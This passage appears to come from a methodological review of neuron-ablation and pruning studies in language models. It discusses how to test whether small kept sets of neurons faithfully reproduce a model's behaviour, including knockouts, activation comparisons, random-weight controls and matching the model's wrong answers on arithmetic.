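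Most of the studies of dense models, including those by Nikankin and colleagues and Arora and colleagues, ran the first check. But their new prompts had the same form as the old ones, and Drori's same-gender sentences show why such a test can be too easy. Even agreement on unfamiliar prompts would not show that the intact model relies on the kept neurons, because two models can reach the same answers in different ways. Lange gives the example of two models that multiply perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school.

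Knockout tests are also fairly common. In the experiments by Nikankin, Arora, Naganna and their colleagues, the damage from knocking out the selected neurons suggests that the intact model probably used them, but it is weaker evidence about what those neurons do. In the example of A and B, removing A from the intact model leaves B unopposed and changes the output, even though the model never used A alone to choose between "is" and "when".

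Shilov and colleagues, who used ordinary text to search for small groups of neurons, came closest to comparing errors. They measured each group with KL divergence, which penalises a group even for turning the model's wrong prediction into a right one.

The dense-model studies rarely seem to compare internal activations between the intact and ablated models, though some designs make this check unnecessary. Feucht and colleagues pruned only layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, so the 28 kept neurons received their normal inputs from the intact earlier layers and had their normal activations. A test that prunes 16 layers does not guarantee this. Researchers could record each kept neuron's activation on the same prompts with and without ablation and report the correlation. For example, a neuron that Nikankin and colleagues label as active for answers from 150 to 180 should still respond to that range when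 the other neurons are mean-ablated.

None of these studies appears to have run its search on a random-weight copy of the model. Such a test would have to report the raw score, because faithfulness divides by the gap between the intact and fully ablated models, which is close to zero in a random network. A meaningless task in the trained model would be easier to set up. For agreement, one could rank neurons by how much they favour the wrong verb, keep the top 200, and check whether the model now completes "The parents" with "is". If it did so reliably, the success of 200 neurons on the real task would be much less impressive. Testing random sets of neurons doesn't replace this control, because it shows only that the choice of neurons matters, which would also be true if the search had built a solution that the intact model doesn't use.

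The evidence for the dense models is still better than these gaps might suggest. Their neurons were ranked by their measured or estimated effect on the intact model, and knockouts confirmed that several of the selected sets were important. Rescaling also seems less of a problem for the arithmetic result. Nikankin and colleagues divide the correct answer's logit by the largest logit, and a change in the final divisor scales both equally, so the ratio stays the same. Rescaling before earlier layers could still affect the ratio, and a change in the final divisor would alter a logit difference.

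### What the correct answers hide

Nikankin and colleagues selected only prompts that the model answers correctly. This is reasonable for locating a mechanism, but not for testing whether a kept set of neurons behaves like the model, because it rules out one of the most useful checks, which is whether the kept set reproduces the model's errors.

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems. One kept set of neurons solves all 100, while another solves the same 60 and gives the model's own wrong answers to the other 40. The usual test includes only the 60 problems the model solves, so both sets have perfect accuracy. On all 100, the first matches the model's answers 60 percent of the time and the second 100 percent, so only the second is a good candidate for what the model does.

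Nikankin and colleagues examined a sample of wrong answers but didn't test whether the model would still give the same wrong answers with all neurons except the heuristic ones ablated.

GPT-J would be a good model for trying this, because most of its wrong sums are off by exactly 10. If it made the same mistakes on the same problems with only the 1 percent of neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark kept, the match would be hard to explain as an accident of the ablation. Correct answers to those problems would be ambiguous, because the model might be computing them in a new way, or the ablation might have silenced other neurons that normally cause the mistakes.
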